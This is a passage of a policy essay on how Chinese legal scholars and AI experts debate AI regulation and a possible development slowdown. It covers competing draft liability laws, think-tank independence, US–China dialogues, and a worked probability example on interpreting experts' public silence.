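Chinese scholars have disagreed openly about how to regulate AI. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted competing AI laws, which differ on who should pay when a model causes harm, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). The draft from the China University of Political Science and Law would make a developer fully liable, alongside others, if it knew or should have known about the model's misuse. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft would make providers prove they were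 not at fault. Nanjing University's draft would divide the cost among developers, providers and users according to how much each contributed to the harm.

The state academy's published draft includes other proposals that would cost Chinese AI companies money. Companies would have to set up systems for whistleblowers, and any company that retaliated against an employee for reporting a safety problem would pay at least a year's wages. Providers of AI agents would have to let users stop the agent and withdraw its permissions.

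Such drafts can also influence legislation. A law professor at Renmin University led an expert draft of a personal data law in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process. The law China adopted in 2021 resembles his draft in some respects. Experts can therefore seriously debate how the state should govern AI. But the three drafts do not show that experts are equally free to argue that China should develop AI more slowly, which would challenge a goal Xi has set.

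### Dependence on companies

An organisation that wants to judge whether an unreleased model is dangerous also depends on its developer for access and training records. It may lose that cooperation if it criticises the developer too harshly. CAICT can risk publishing bad test results because its ministry oversees the industry and companies cannot easily ignore it. Concordia AI lacks that protection and needs developers as co-authors and speakers.

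Commercial ties can also encourage warnings about AI. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and one of the founders of AI research in China, has said that people will lose control of machines that become more intelligent than they are. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safety products. Logogram points out that this gives him some incentive to emphasise the dangers, although he has held similar views for years.

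Lack of access to American models is a harder problem. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack skills that it considered too dangerous to release. According to ChinaFile, Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it. Anthropic had good reason to refuse, but the refusal affects the argument over a slowdown because much of the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from inside a few American companies. Chinese advisers cannot check this evidence, so they have to rely on the companies that are asking for a slowdown, one of which also supports export controls on China. This makes Gong Ke's demand for evidence easier to understand.

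### Suspicion in Washington

Even if a Chinese organisation overcame these obstacles, many Americans would doubt its motives. ChinaFile describes critics who say that China has a long record of insincerity in military and arms control talks. They expect Beijing to use AI talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. The contributor who reports this concedes that it may be true.

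The critics can cite China's official 2015 policy, which says that think tanks should "send China's voice out on the international stage" and increase the country's influence. A think tank that joins a foreign dialogue is therefore doing one of the jobs the Party has given it. According to China Focus, Western researchers also avoid some joint projects because they are unsure whether a Chinese co-author speaks for herself.

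The charge can mean several things, some better supported than others. Chinese participants do use the talks to object to chip controls, as Xiao Qian and the scholars at Fudan have done openly. They probably also report what they hear, as American participants do. Neither requires deception, and Americans who expect both can still learn from the talks.

Logogram considers it very unlikely that China talks about AI safety to persuade Americans to hold back while it races ahead, which is a more serious version of the charge. This is because most of the scientists' warnings in its study appeared in Chinese on Chinese platforms, often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. The warnings have mainly influenced Chinese opinion.

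The events of 2026 are also hard to reconcile with a plan by Beijing to use its scholars to slow American AI down. The scholars could have praised Amodei's call for a slowdown, but instead state media attacked the idea and prominent experts argued against it in Hong Kong.

That still does not show that the organisations are independent, because a government can sincerely worry about AI and also use its scholars to improve its image. Spending is harder to fake than speeches, and the organisations' records on safety research vary. According to Logogram, Shanghai AI Laboratory supports one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China, while the Beijing Academy of AI has produced relatively little safety research despite its chairman's frequent warnings.

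China Focus argues that Americans should treat the dialogues as "intelligence, not concession", since they provide information about Chinese thinking that is otherwise hard to get. It wants Congress to invite participants to brief it and to ensure that research funding does not depend on avoiding Chinese colleagues. It also asks Chinese institutes to publish their methods and let outsiders review their governance. Concordia AI could start by naming its funders.

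Few of the Americans who attend the dialogues currently shape US policy. The more influential security think tanks in Washington rely on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry, according to China Focus. Some people are involved in both these think tanks and the dialogues, but the two mostly work separately. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that govern AI, which did little to encourage officials to seek out people who meet Chinese experts.

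As a result, American policy experts can be unaware that China is discussing AI risks at all. In 2025 Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence think tank, told a congressional hearing he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". By then Chinese scientists had signed several joint statements on those risks, and Concordia AI had been reporting on the discussion in English for years. Chinese experts who hope to influence American policy through Track 2 may thus take a political risk at home to reach Americans who have little say in that policy.

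### What silence on a slowdown can tell outsiders

Given these reasons for caution, the absence of public support for a slowdown is poor evidence of what Chinese experts think. In an example with invented numbers, half of 1,000 experts privately support a slowdown and half oppose it. Among the supporters, 85% say nothing in public because speaking is risky. Among the opponents, 95% say nothing because most people never comment on anything. The rest publicly call for restraint, including a few opponents who might sign a joint text to please foreign colleagues. Of the 900 silent experts, 425, or about 47%, support a slowdown, which is close to the 50% in the whole group.

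| | Privately support a slowdown | Privately oppose it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 425 | 475 | 900 |
| Publicly call for restraint | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A rare and risky public statement is much more informative about an expert's views than the silence that nearly all experts keep. An outsider who knows nothing about an expert would put the chance that she opposes a slowdown at 50%. Learning that she has been silent raises that chance only to about 53%. Learning that she has publicly called for restraint raises the chance that she supports a slowdown from 50% to 75%.

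The result also depends on what the outsider believed beforehand. If the outsider already thought there was an 80% chance that she opposed a slowdown, her silence would raise that to about 82%. A public call for restraint would raise the chance that she supported a slowdown from 20% to about 43%, so she would still be slightly more likely to oppose it.

The example leaves out people who speak against a slowdown, which is safe in China because it agrees with the official position. Suppose that 200 of the 500 opponents do so, 25 still call for restraint, and 275 are silent. Then 425 of the 700 silent experts, or about 61%, are supporters, so silence is evidence of support. The true numbers are unknown, so outsiders cannot be sure whether silence makes support more or less likely.

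Public opposition to a slowdown is not conclusive evidence of what someone thinks either, since some people who privately support one may repeat the official view when a journalist asks. But it should count for more than silence, particularly if the speaker gives detailed reasons that the government has not supplied.

### Caution or simple disagreement?

Many Chinese experts may say little in favour of a slowdown because they think it is a bad idea. Assuming they secretly agree with Amodei would be condescending and would make the theory impossible to disprove.

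Differences in outlook could explain much of the disagreement. Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction had deeply influenced the people building AI in the West, who believe they are creating the future they read about when young. Logogram replies, in effect, that Chinese researchers have read the science fiction too. Martin Chorzempa gave Thompson the more practical explanation that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers and think they can use the solutions American laboratories find to the hard problems of alignment and security. Developers who expect this have less reason to slow down while others look for those solutions.

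The example of Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, shows how hard it is to choose between the explanations. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. In a mid-2025 interview he said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, and that people should therefore improve their defences rather than slow down AI. He gave no sign that he regretted signing the letter.

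Huang may have become more cautious as the government put more emphasis on AI. But he made the remark more than a year before the Foreign Ministry rejected a slowdown. He has also repeatedly predicted that AGI will arrive around 2045, and someone who expects to have 20 years may reasonably prefer to use that time to work on defences. Sincere disagreement seems somewhat more likely in his case, though one interview is limited evidence.

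Statements made before the government took a position are useful because the speaker had less to fear. Huang's signature shows that a senior Chinese scientist could publicly support a pause in 2023. The Fudan researchers criticised Anthropic in June 2026, three months before the Foreign Ministry responded, which suggests they were not simply following the ministry. But the Party had favoured rapid AI development for years, so the researchers could easily have guessed the official position.

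An anonymous survey would be better evidence of why few Chinese experts publicly support a slowdown, but none seems to have been published. Support should be much higher in such a survey than in public if experts are staying silent out of fear, but also low if they disagree with a slowdown.

Experts asked whether they support an AI slowdown might not trust a promise of anonymity, but survey researchers can hide individual answers with a coin toss. Each expert secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the researchers can still estimate how many experts support a slowdown. If 60% of answers are "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the experts support a slowdown. A foreign organisation would still need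 permission to run such a survey in China, and might not get it for a question about slowing AI.

Chinese researchers who work abroad can speak more freely, and a survey at American laboratories could compare them with colleagues who do similar jobs. But people who emigrate may have held different opinions before they left, and they also pick up the views of those around them. Some have relatives in China or hope to return, so they may be cautious too. Surveying the same people before they leave and again a few years later would help.

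If Beijing announced that it would consider a slowdown, many experts would probably support it within days. Their support would be weak evidence of what they thought before, because some of them would only be following the new line. Detailed proposals for verifying a slowdown would be stronger evidence if they appeared within the same few days, because work on them must have begun while the government still opposed the idea.
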